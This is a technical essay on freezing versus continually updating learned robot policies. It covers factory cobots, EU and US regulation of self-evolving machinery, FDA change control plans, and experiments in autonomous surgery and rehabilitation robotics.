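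### Sensing, stopping and doing the job

The arm's own joint sensors are enough to enforce a maximum speed, a boundary for the tool or a rule that a screwdriver points downwards, and cobots already measure each joint angle twice. A limit that depends on people or objects needs a scanner or camera. If the filter shares a camera with the policy, a frozen image can cause errors in both.

Rushby discusses a way to combine sensors that may fail, in which each sensor reports a range instead of a single value. Suppose three sensors put a person at 1.8 to 2.0 m, 1.9 to 2.1 m and 0.4 to 0.6 m, and at most one of them is faulty. At least two ranges must contain the true distance, so the person is 1.9 to 2.0 m away, where the first two overlap. To tolerate up to f faulty sensors, the method needs 2f + 1 in total. It works only if the engineer is right about f. For example, three cameras that feed copies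 of the same network may all miss a worker in an unfamiliar coat, and then the assumption of at most one fault is wrong.

A safe controller also needs a safe state to go to, and standing still is not always safe. If a suction gripper holds a 2 kg casting and the stop cuts its air supply, the casting falls. If the arm has trapped a hand against the fixture, stopping keeps the hand trapped, and backing away would be better. In Neuromeka's soldering cell, an arm that stopped in the wrong place could leave a hot iron against a cable. The engineer has to plan a different response for each case, and the supervisor has to select the right one. To do that, the supervisor may need to track whether the gripper is holding something and what lies beneath it, which makes the supervisor more complicated and harder to verify.

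Frequent interventions reduce output. If a policy causes three stops an hour and the robot resumes by itself after 10 seconds, the factory loses less than 1% of its production time. If each stop instead lasts five minutes because an operator has to come over, inspect the cell and restart it, the loss is 25%. It therefore matters commercially that CSI:Cobot's controllers can resume work. An intervention can also push the arm into a position that was rare in the training data, where the policy is more likely to make another bad proposal. In the worst case, the policy keeps proposing moves towards a boundary and the filter keeps blocking them, so the cell is safe but produces nothing.

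Even a perfect filter would not make the policy perform its task well. In the camera-fault tests by Suh and colleagues, an outside limit could have prevented π0.5's excessive joint speeds, but it would not have given the policy better information about the task. A filter also would not have reduced the packing errors at Erlangen, because a badly folded bag breaks no limit on speed, force or position.

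### Comparison with freezing the task

A manufacturer that keeps a learned policy and limits it from outside has to establish what the limits prevent, and separately show that the policy works well enough. If it instead extracts the learned task as a fixed program, it has to establish what that program does.

| | Extracted program | Learned policy inside fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The integrator knows the path, or a small region around it | The integrator knows only the region, speeds and forces that the limits allow |
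| Adaptability | The robot handles the variations that the engineer wrote into the program | The policy may handle others, as far as its training and the limits permit |
| Burden of proof for safety | The standard assessment, with measurements along the path | The same assessment for the worst permitted motion, plus evidence for any new filter, its sensors and its safe state |
| After a change to the task software | The engineer checks the new program and any new path | The proof about the limits still holds, but the policy needs new performance tests |

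The last row is the strongest argument for outside limits. A company that retrains its policy every month could keep the same verified filter, but if it extracted a program from each new policy, it would have to review every program. This advantage disappears if the company also introduces a new gripper or a sharper part, because the old limits may no longer be safe.

For peg insertion, the extracted program is easier to justify because its spiral search stays within about 1.5 mm of a known point and the integrator can approve it without a new safety component. A learned policy would have to insert noticeably more pegs to be worth the cost of verifying and certifying a filter. Manufacturers can also combine the two approaches, as Neuromeka did with a state machine that called its networks only for short movements.

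The case for limiting a learned policy from outside is stronger when nobody can write an adequate program, as with a pile of scrambled bags. Bags are soft and light, and the arms can move slowly, so existing certified speed and force limits may be enough without a new filter. The manufacturer would still have to make the policy much more reliable than the one at Erlangen.

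## What freezing costs when the factory changes, and how the law treats updates

An extracted program works as tested only while the factory stays close to the conditions in which engineers tuned it. The peg program searches within 1.5 mm of the point where it expects the hole. Suppose the holes scatter around that point in a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of σ along each of two axes. The chance that a hole lies further away than the search radius r is

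P(miss) = e^(−r²/2σ²)

With σ at 0.5 mm, the search misses about 1.1% of holes. If the fixtures wear until σ reaches 0.8 mm, it misses about 17%. Nobody has edited the program, and its checksum still matches the approved version. (The peg's clearance lets the last turn of the spiral catch a few holes slightly further out, which lowers these figures to about 0.9% and 16%.)

| Scatter on each axis | Holes the 1.5 mm search misses | Holes over 1 mm from the expected point | Radius needed to miss only 1.1% | Longest search at that radius |
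|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 1.1% | 14% | 1.5 mm | 5.9 s |
| 0.6 mm | 4.4% | 25% | 1.8 mm | 8.5 s |
| 0.7 mm | 10% | 36% | 2.1 mm | 11.5 s |
| 0.8 mm | 17% | 46% | 2.4 mm | 15.1 s |

In a shift of 500 pegs, misses rise from about 6 to 86. After each miss, the robot lifts the peg, stops and calls the operator. If clearing a stop takes a minute, the operator spends 86 minutes of the shift on them. Somebody who needs ten seconds to insert a peg by hand could do all 500 in 83 minutes, so with this wear the robot no longer saves any labour.

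A network with frozen weights can decline in the same way, and this is harder to predict because the network has no search radius to put into a formula. A policy that kept learning might have widened its search as the fixtures wore, but it might also have begun to press with more force than anyone had tested.

### Repairing a frozen task

The peg program can measure drift, because the radius at which it finds a hole is roughly the hole's distance from the expected point. Among 100 pegs, the number of holes more than 1 mm from that point would rise from about 14 to 46 as σ grew from 0.5 to 0.8 mm. Chance typically moves the count of 14 by only 3 or 4. An engineer who logs the radius could notice the wear within a few hours of production, probably well before σ reached 0.8 mm.

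The log can also show what kind of change has happened. If somebody knocks the fixture 1 mm to the left and the scatter stays at 0.5 mm, the search misses about 21% of holes, and most of the holes it finds lie on the left. The engineer then only has to teach the robot one new point. If worn fixtures have widened the scatter, replacing them with identical new ones may be the cheapest repair, since it restores the conditions the program was tuned and assessed for.

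If the change is permanent, perhaps because a new supplier's parts vary more, the engineer collects data from the new parts, runs the learning again, writes the new values into the program and tests it. This is much easier if the company has kept the original simulator or test cell, the scoring rules and the training records. The integrator then checks whether the new motion brings the gripper close to anything that could trap a hand, and measures the contact again if it does.

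Even a small repair can go wrong. At a radius of 2.4 mm, the search may take 15 seconds, but the program stops after 9, and about 3 of those are for pushing the peg in. An engineer who changes the radius but forgets the time limit will see almost no improvement.

Whether relearning is worthwhile depends mainly on how many parts the factory still has to make. In this illustration, every program change requires 6 hours of reassessment. Editing the two numbers adds 2 hours, and a full relearning adds 18.

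| Response to the wider scatter | Skilled work before restarting | Operator's time per peg |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | None | 10.3 s |
| Insert the pegs by hand | None | 10 s |
| Edit the radius and time limit | 8 hours | 0.7 s |
| Relearn all the settings | 24 hours | 0.7 s |

If an hour of anyone's time costs the same, the edit breaks even with manual work after about 3,100 pegs, or six shifts, and relearning after about 9,300 pegs, or 19 shifts. Relearning would be a waste here because the formula already gives the right radius. It makes more sense when several settings interact and nobody can calculate the best combination, as in the peg experiment by Mayr and colleagues. If the edited peg program still missed 5% of holes and a relearned one missed 1.1%, relearning would make up for its extra 16 hours after about 25,000 pegs.

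Product variety greatly increases the time each cycle adds per peg. A 24-hour cycle adds 4.3 seconds to each peg in a run of 20,000 identical ones. If the factory instead makes 20 variants in batches of 1,000 and each variant needs its own cycle, the added time is 86 seconds per peg, more than eight times as long as inserting the peg by hand. Even if learning took no time, the 6 hours of reassessment would add about 22 seconds per peg, which is still longer than inserting it by hand.

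An integrator can reduce that burden by assessing a range of settings at the start, for example every search radius up to 3 mm and every force up to 8 newtons. If relearning stays within that range, the new values need a performance test but no new contact measurements. Even the most hazardous combination of settings in the range has to be safe, so the robot may run a little slower than it would with a single approved setting.

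### The Machinery Regulation

Planning for changes in advance also matters in European law. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Machines lawfully on the market before that date may stay there. A factory that builds a cell for its own use has the duties of a manufacturer under the regulation.

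For most machines, the manufacturer still does its own assessment before attaching the CE mark. Annex I lists the exceptions. For products in Part A, the manufacturer must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. For products in Part B, it must do so unless it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

Two of the six entries in Part A cover systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One is for safety components sold separately, and the other is for systems built into a machine. The notified body may examine a representative design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or examine a single machine.

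*Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, limit the assessment of a built-in system to that system, so the notified body does not have to assess the whole cell.

Neither entry covers a policy that inserts pegs, because it does not ensure a safety function. The network in Neuromeka's cell at Pohang does ensure one, because it stops the arm when it detects a person. Whether such a network needs a notified body depends on whether its behaviour is "self-evolving".

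Another rule, not limited to safety functions, also covers machines with self-evolving behaviour. If such a machine is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond "its defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Any software-based safety system must be able to record its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year.

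A certified boundary on the tool's position can keep the tool within its movement space, but a VLA model given a new instruction could do a different task inside that space. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to lock the instruction or add a monitor that tracks the steps of the job.

Other requirements in the Machinery Regulation apply regardless of how the manufacturer produced the software. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A part the machine is holding must not fall, which is relevant to a policy that drops a casting after a camera fault. The machine must also identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of changes to it. A locked program with a version number and a checksum helps to meet that last requirement.

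### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it does not make clear whether the term covers most machine learning systems, which do all their learning before deployment and then run with fixed parameters (Intertek, 2025).

On the narrow reading, the term covers only systems that can still change after delivery. The regulation's recitals, which explain its aims but don't create rules, support this reading. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" that can only execute certain automated functions. A frozen network on the production robot cannot learn if the robot contains no learning software.

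The binding text supports the same reading because it requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" during its life, and a frozen network has no intended evolution. *Control systems in the new regulation*, a French technical article, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties, so a system can presumably have the first without the second.

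Intertek prefers a broader reading, in which a system's capabilities matter and not just when it learned them. The best support for this is recital 54, whose reasons for requiring a notified body include dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. Freezing the weights of a network that detects people does not make it less dependent on its training data or easier to understand. The network can still miss a worker in an unfamiliar coat, and an outside assessor might catch that kind of failure.

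The narrow reading fits the wording better, because if every trained network were self-evolving, the legislators could have written "machine learning" and left out "self-evolving". But a court could give considerable weight to the stated reasons, which fit the broad reading better. An extracted program is the safest choice under either reading because it contains no trained network.

The table applies both readings to a cell that is not otherwise listed in Annex I. "Control rules" means the rule on task and movement space and its accompanying duties, assuming the machine is designed for varying levels of autonomy.

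| System in the cell | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted peg program | Manufacturer's own assessment | Manufacturer's own assessment |
| Frozen network that inserts pegs | Manufacturer's own assessment | Manufacturer's own assessment, with the control rules |
| Frozen network that stops the arm near people | Manufacturer's own assessment | Notified body, with the control rules |
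| Network that keeps learning to insert pegs | Manufacturer's own assessment, with the control rules | Manufacturer's own assessment, with the control rules |
| Network that keeps learning when to stop the arm | Notified body, with the control rules | Notified body, with the control rules |

Freezing therefore matters most legally for a network that performs a safety function, and only if the narrow reading is right. For a network that only inserts pegs, freezing removes at most some control rules. The manufacturer still has to show that the cell is safe, and freezing the weights makes that easier whichever reading is right.

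Even on the narrow reading, a company that sells a frozen person detector as a separate product may need a notified body. Devices that detect people are in Part B of Annex I, so the company could assess its detector without one only if harmonised standards covered all the relevant requirements. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) suggest that meeting this condition will be difficult at first. Experts were reviewing about 670 existing standards for use under the new regulation, and the Commission expected to restrict some that did not cover new requirements such as AI safety.

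Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. But according to the same minutes, a product with such a certificate may need a supplementary one for the new AI or cybersecurity requirements.

The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, and one of its working groups is dealing with AI safety functions. The guide may favour one reading, but the Commission has confirmed that it will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the expert group endorsed the first four chapters, which cover cybersecurity, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The editors had not fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions, but the Commission still planned to publish the complete guide before the end of the year. Until the guide appears, a manufacturer with a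 frozen network in a safety function has to choose a reading and be ready to defend it, or pay for a notified body that it may not need.

### When an update makes somebody the manufacturer

A wider search or a retrained policy changes a machine that already has its CE mark. The Machinery Regulation calls a change a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

- Somebody makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
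- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- Dealing with that risk requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must reassess the affected machine. Under Recital 26, they should not have to repeat tests on unaffected parts of an assembly.

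Increasing the peg program's search radius from 1.5 to 2.4 mm would probably not be a substantial change, since the gripper moves less than a millimetre further and needs no new safeguard. But a retrained policy might swing a heavy casting over where a worker stands. If the factory then has to install a scanner and connect it to the safety controller, and the manufacturer had not planned for this, the change is substantial.

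A retrained policy may fall between these cases if it increases the risk but lowering an existing speed limit is enough to deal with it. The change does not seem to meet the definition, because the factory has added no guard or protective device. The factory still has to control the risk, because employers have a separate duty under EU workplace law to keep equipment safe.

A manufacturer can avoid many of these questions by planning updates before the sale. Under Recital 32, the risk assessment should cover software updates the manufacturer foresees at that point. For the peg program, the manufacturer could assess the whole range of radii and forces and describe how a customer may choose new values within it. This is harder with a neural network, because an assessor can't predict how the arm will move from a plan to "retrain every month". The manufacturer would need fixed outside limits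 and a test that every new version must pass. Medical regulators have a formal procedure for such plans.

Even a planned update must involve a notified body where the law requires one. A type examination approves a particular design, so a manufacturer would normally have to consult the notified body about a retrained version of a network that was approved this way to perform a safety function.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

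The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that are safety components of other products. The version adopted in 2024 would have applied those requirements directly to machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, changed this. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

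The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only a few articles of the Act apply directly, mainly those on classification and amending other laws. As a result, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should not, in principle, have to carry out a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The requirements will return through machinery law, because the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own standards on these points, a manufacturer may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

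A manufacturer that puts a learned cell into service in early 2027 will therefore have to follow the existing Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour. It may face further requirements for new machines about a year and a half later.

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The introduction to the Omnibus excludes systems intended solely for automation or better performance, so a policy that inserts pegs would seem to be excluded. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A policy that can drop a 2 kg casting on somebody's foot might therefore count as a safety component, even though its purpose is automation.

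That alone would not make the policy high-risk. Under the AI Act's original test, a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment, and an ordinary cobot cell does not. A frozen network that stops the arm near people is harder to classify, because under that test it is high-risk if the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body. The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" may therefore also determine whether the new AI requirements apply to the network.

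### The position in the United States

No US federal agency approves a cobot cell before a factory uses it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The robot standard R15.06 is voluntary, although an inspector or a court may use it as evidence of what a careful employer would have done.

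Federal workplace law has no equivalent of the EU's category for self-evolving behaviour, so freezing a policy does not change who has to approve it. Freezing does help the employer after an accident, because the employer can show which version was running and which tests it had passed.

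## Surgical and rehabilitation robots

A US factory needs no federal approval to start a cobot cell, but a company normally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a surgical robot in the country. Most makers use the 510(k) route, showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, its "predicate". The De Novo route is for devices that have no predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which takes much more time and money. In each case FDA reviews the robot together with its intended use, so the maker of a bone-milling robot has to show that it mills bone safely, whereas the maker of a cobot arm can leave the task to the integrator.

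### Working on a patient

Cobots protect people by avoiding contact or keeping it mild, but a surgical robot has to cut, burn or pierce the person it works on. A force limit helps little when a correct incision and a wrong one 3 mm away need the same force. Safety depends on where the tool is, what tissue it touches and whether the operation has reached the right step. In a factory, most of these factors would affect the quality of the work rather than safety.

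Stopping can also do harm. A robot that is clamping a bleeding vessel should keep clamping it. If a needle is halfway through the bowel when the arm locks, the patient's next breath may tear the tissue. A robot that supports someone's weight during walking practice can't just cut its power mid-step.

*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, an article on autonomous surgery, identifies anatomy as the main difficulty. Bodies differ, organs can look alike, and tissue shifts as the patient breathes and the bowel contracts. Suppose breathing moves an organ smoothly back and forth over 10 mm every 4 seconds. At its fastest the organ moves at π × 10/4, or about 8 mm/s, so a robot acting on an image 0.2 seconds old would be about 1.6 mm off. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) contrasts surgery with industrial automation, which follows fixed sequences, and adds that a useful robotic assistant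 would have to adapt to each surgeon's preferences.

Unlike most factory robots, a surgical robot has a supervisor. According to *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, surgeons keep the main authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. A surgeon who watches every movement can catch mistakes that would be unacceptable in an unattended machine, provided there is time to react. If the surgeon takes half a second to react, an instrument moving at 50 mm/s travels 25 mm in that time.

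### What cleared robots do

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched for robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots, including 15 older ones that had gained new capabilities in that period. They graded each robot's autonomy on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Example |
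|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | Da Vinci, which follows the surgeon's hands |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3 | Generates a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone |
| 4 and 5 | Operates with little or no human involvement | 0 | None |

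TSolution One's software plans the cut from a scan of the patient's joint, and the surgeon reviews the plan. The surgical team then registers the bone by matching its real position to the scan. The robot mills the cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor. The path is new for each patient but final before the cutter starts, much like a fixed program on a cobot.

Bone suits this method because it hardly deforms. The registration still has to be accurate, since an error of one degree causes a shift of about 0.9 mm in a cut that is 50 mm from the centre of rotation. If the patient can move, the robot also has to shift its plan to match. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot that takes the position, angle and depth of each implant from a scan, then tracks small head movements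 with an infrared camera as it drills.

The level numbers vary between sources. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* puts it at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* uses a scale on which most commercial systems are at Level 0. The levels also don't measure risk, which depends on the procedure, as Lee and colleagues point out.

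Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features described in their FDA documents. Those features helped line up the patient, move the camera and take measurements. The makers of three others advertised AI or machine learning that the FDA summaries did not mention. One of them, Venus Concept, says the machine learning in its hair-transplant robot "learns new patterns to deliver continuous improvement". Lee and colleagues did not investigate the discrepancy, so it is unclear whether the software in a clinic changes with use.

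Lee and colleagues also found clinical test data for only 19 robots, or 39%, including all three at Level 3. No later count of this kind seems to have replaced theirs. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats their percentages but gives suturing as an example of what the Level 3 robots can do, whereas the three that Lee and colleagues found mill bone, guide prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

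### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. A network with frozen weights is usually locked in this sense, unless it draws random numbers as it computes.

A maker can retrain a locked model and release the result as a new locked version. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker normally has to make a new submission to FDA. The 2019 paper proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress later wrote into law. FDA reviews the plan along with the original device, and the maker can then release the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

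FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The example below is an invented plan for a bone-milling robot that uses a neural network to outline the bone in a scan.

| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out in advance | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and its limits | Retrain the network on more scans from the same type of scanner |
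| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and update procedure | On 400 new scans, at least 98% of outlines must be within 1 mm |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | A wrong outline could make the robot cut too deep, so the surgeon still checks every plan |

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar about the previous version of the text, covers the details. The description should specify whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether they go to every device or only some. Automatic updates are possible, but FDA suggests setting clear boundaries on them. Every change needs its own tests and acceptance criteria, and FDA officials recommended planning only a limited number of specific changes.

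Their worked example was an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allowed the maker to retrain the software to work faster if accuracy stayed above a set level. A new version processed images 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the maker could release it after documenting the change. The maker then wanted to use the system with a different dose of its imaging drug. This change needed a new submission because the plan did not cover it and it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

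An update also falls outside the plan if it misses a pass mark or if the maker departs from the agreed test method. Most such updates will need a new submission. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan for a knee robot could not turn it into a spine robot. But the maker may plan to retrain the model for a particular group of patients within the population FDA originally authorised. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding such cases (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

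Lee and colleagues discuss "predicate creep", in which a chain of 510(k) clearances gradually leads to a much more complex device. A maker that uses a device with a change control plan as its predicate has to compare its own product with the version from before any changes under the plan, so unreviewed updates can't become part of the chain.

The law allows these plans for every type of device, but it is unclear whether FDA has authorised one for a robot that moves an instrument in or on a patient, rather than for software that analyses images. A learned policy would be harder to test than imaging software. A maker can run a retrained imaging network on thousands of stored scans, but a policy's movements affect what its camera records next, and stored recordings don't show what would have followed a different movement. The protocol would probably have to include tests in a simulator, on artificial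 tissue or on animals.

### Learned surgery in the laboratory

Researchers have tested autonomous surgery on artificial tissue, live animals and organs from dead animals. The table compares three experiments on animals or their organs.

| Experiment | Tissue | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2022 | Bowel of four live pigs | About 66% of stitches right at the first attempt | Approved the plan |
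| SRT-H, 2025 | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body | All eight procedures completed | Did not intervene |
| Appendectomy, 2026 | Four live rabbits | Three operations completed | Chose each phase and could take over |

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed together two ends of bowel in four pigs. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* explains that a neural network found where the line of stitches should start and end. A person approved the plan, and *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* reports that the robot then worked independently. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that its stitches were more consistent in spacing and size than those of expert surgeons.

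*Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR completed 66.28% of stitches on the first attempt, with an average of 0.34 hesitations per stitch. The robot often had to try again, but the finished stitches were consistent. It used learning mainly for perception, while engineers designed the planning and placed markers on the tissue.

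The Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy (SRT-H) also learned its movements. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it for the part of gallbladder removal in which a surgeon clips and cuts a duct and an artery. It has two learned policies, one above the other. The upper policy views the scene and gives an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. The lower policy turns that instruction into movements of a da Vinci robot.

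The training set contained about 18,000 demonstrations. *ImitateCholec*, which describes the published dataset, reports 34 procedures and about 20 hours, and divides the clipping and cutting into 17 tasks. For some demonstrations, people deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. The robot needed corrections and made them itself. In one case on the *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier approached both tubes and the upper policy redirected it to one.

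Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* quotes Kim as saying that AI models "can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy". Eight successes are too few to establish that. At 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 31%. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all 17 would be

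0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84.

Even if about one procedure in six failed, eight successes in a row would happen about a quarter of the time. The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, although the policy worked despite red dye that was absent from its training data. Electronics360 reports that the robot took longer than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned policy in live animals. The team attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits. A policy trained on these demonstrations controlled two general-purpose Franka FR3 arms and removed the appendix from three of four other rabbits. One failure in four is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

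The policy could request electric current for cutting, but the request had to pass five checks. Its signal had to exceed a threshold twice in a row, the cutting instrument had to be closed, and the system had to be armed with the operator's interlock engaged. An engineer might put a similar small run-time limit around a factory policy. These checks prevent some accidental activations, but they do not confirm that the closed instrument is holding the right tissue.

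A separate network was supposed to recognise the phase of the operation, such as lifting or cutting. It failed with the endoscope used for the robot operations because of distribution shift, so the surgeon selected each phase with a key instead.

Yee and colleagues also compared 31 versions of their policy in a simulator before choosing one. The versions that best predicted the surgeon's recorded movements tended to behave less safely when they controlled the simulated arms. A change control plan that tested a retrained policy only against recordings could therefore allow a less safe version.

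Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *SurgVIL* that a policy trained only on artificial tissue may work well there but fail when the background or the look of the tissue changes. They trained policies to pick up a surgical needle and to make the cut in gallbladder removal. Adding surgical videos with estimated instrument movements to the training data substantially improved performance on real tissue.

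The experiment closest to ordinary cobot work is in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026). The surgeon holds the needle and sews while the robot handles the thread. A mistake with the thread usually does less harm than a cut in the wrong place. The researchers conclude that this kind of help is a feasible goal for imitation learning.

Other researchers let a policy improve in stages and freeze it for each test. *EndoRSI* (2026) compared the first and fourth generations of a policy that steers an endoscope, along with other methods, on six pig windpipes. The researchers made 231 attempts but counted the windpipes as the independent samples, because repeated attempts in one animal's windpipe reveal little about results in another's. There seems to be no published trial of a learned policy controlling surgical instruments in a human patient.

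### Rehabilitation robots

Rehabilitation robots help people practise movements, often after a stroke. Some guide the legs through a step or carry part of the patient's weight, and others help an arm reach for a target. Patients may stop trying if the robot helps too much, so many devices adjust their assistance to the patient's performance.

A simple version treats the assistance as a spring that pulls the hand towards the intended path. After each movement n, the software updates the spring's stiffness K from the patient's average error e:

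Kₙ₊₁ = min(K_max, fKₙ + geₙ)

The factor f is slightly below 1, so the help fades unless errors sustain it. The factor g sets how strongly errors increase the help, and K_max is a fixed ceiling. With illustrative values of 0.9 for f, 2 N/m per millimetre of error for g and 300 N/m for K_max, the stiffness settles at 200 N/m for a patient whose errors stay at 10 mm. If the errors shrink to 4 mm, it gradually falls to 80 N/m. Errors of 30 mm would raise it to 600 N/m without the ceiling, which limits it to 300. At that limit, the pull is 15 newtons when the hand is 50 mm off the path. A real device also needs separate limits on force, speed and range of motion.

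The assistance changes with use according to a fixed rule. The maker can test the robot at every stiffness from zero to the upper limit before selling it, just as an integrator can assess a range of search settings in advance.

Good evidence of safety does not mean the treatment works better. In RATULS, a British trial that Helen Rodgers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2019, 770 stroke patients received training with the MIT-Manus arm robot, an equally intensive programme with a therapist, or usual care. The robot and therapist programmes each consisted of three 45-minute sessions a week for 12 weeks.

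| Treatment | Patients whose arm function improved enough at three months |
|---|---|
| Robot-assisted training | 103 of 232 (44%) |
| Intensive programme with a therapist | 118 of 234 (50%) |
| Usual care | 85 of 203 (42%) |

The differences between the robot group and the other two were not statistically significant. The researchers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the treatments. The trial compared whole programmes of therapy, so it can't show whether adaptive assistance works better than fixed assistance on the same robot.

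### Unusual patients and ageing models

A surgeon can learn how a locked robot behaves. A robot that kept learning would also get poor feedback. A robot putting a peg in a hole can detect within seconds whether it succeeded, but a leaking bowel may take days to show and a loose implant much longer. A hospital that performs 200 operations a year with a complication rate of 2% expects four complications, but chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year in 20. If a robot learned something harmful from local cases, the harm could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

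One argument against locking a policy is that it can't learn from patients who were rare in its training data. If it badly handles a patient whose duct and artery are unusually arranged, it will handle the next such patient just as badly. The hospital may also buy a new scanner or endoscope, or begin to treat older patients, after the model is locked. Lee and colleagues ask who ensures that machine-learning models continue to perform adequately over time, and that question remains open when the model is locked.

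But continued learning may not help unusual patients, because most new data come from ordinary ones. Suppose 5% of patients have unusual anatomy, and retraining a model lowers its failure rate from 2% to 1% in ordinary cases but raises it from 20% to 30% in unusual ones. The overall failure rate falls from 2.9% to about 2.5%, so the update looks like an improvement even though it makes the model worse for the patients it already failed most often.

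A separate pass mark for unusual patients would catch this, but only if the test included enough of them. A random set of 400 scans would contain about 20 with unusual anatomy. Even if the model handled all 20 correctly, that would rule out only failure rates above 14%. To rule out a rate above 5%, the maker would need at least 59 such scans without a failure, so it would have to collect them deliberately.

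For surgery, this favours locked versions that the maker replaces after testing, with each group of patients counted separately and performance monitored between updates. While the maker waits for enough unusual cases, patients with such cases depend on the old version, so the robot also needs to recognise a case it can't handle and return control to the surgeon in time. Rehabilitation can allow more adaptation during use, because the robot measures each movement as it happens and the maker can test the full range of assistance beforehand.
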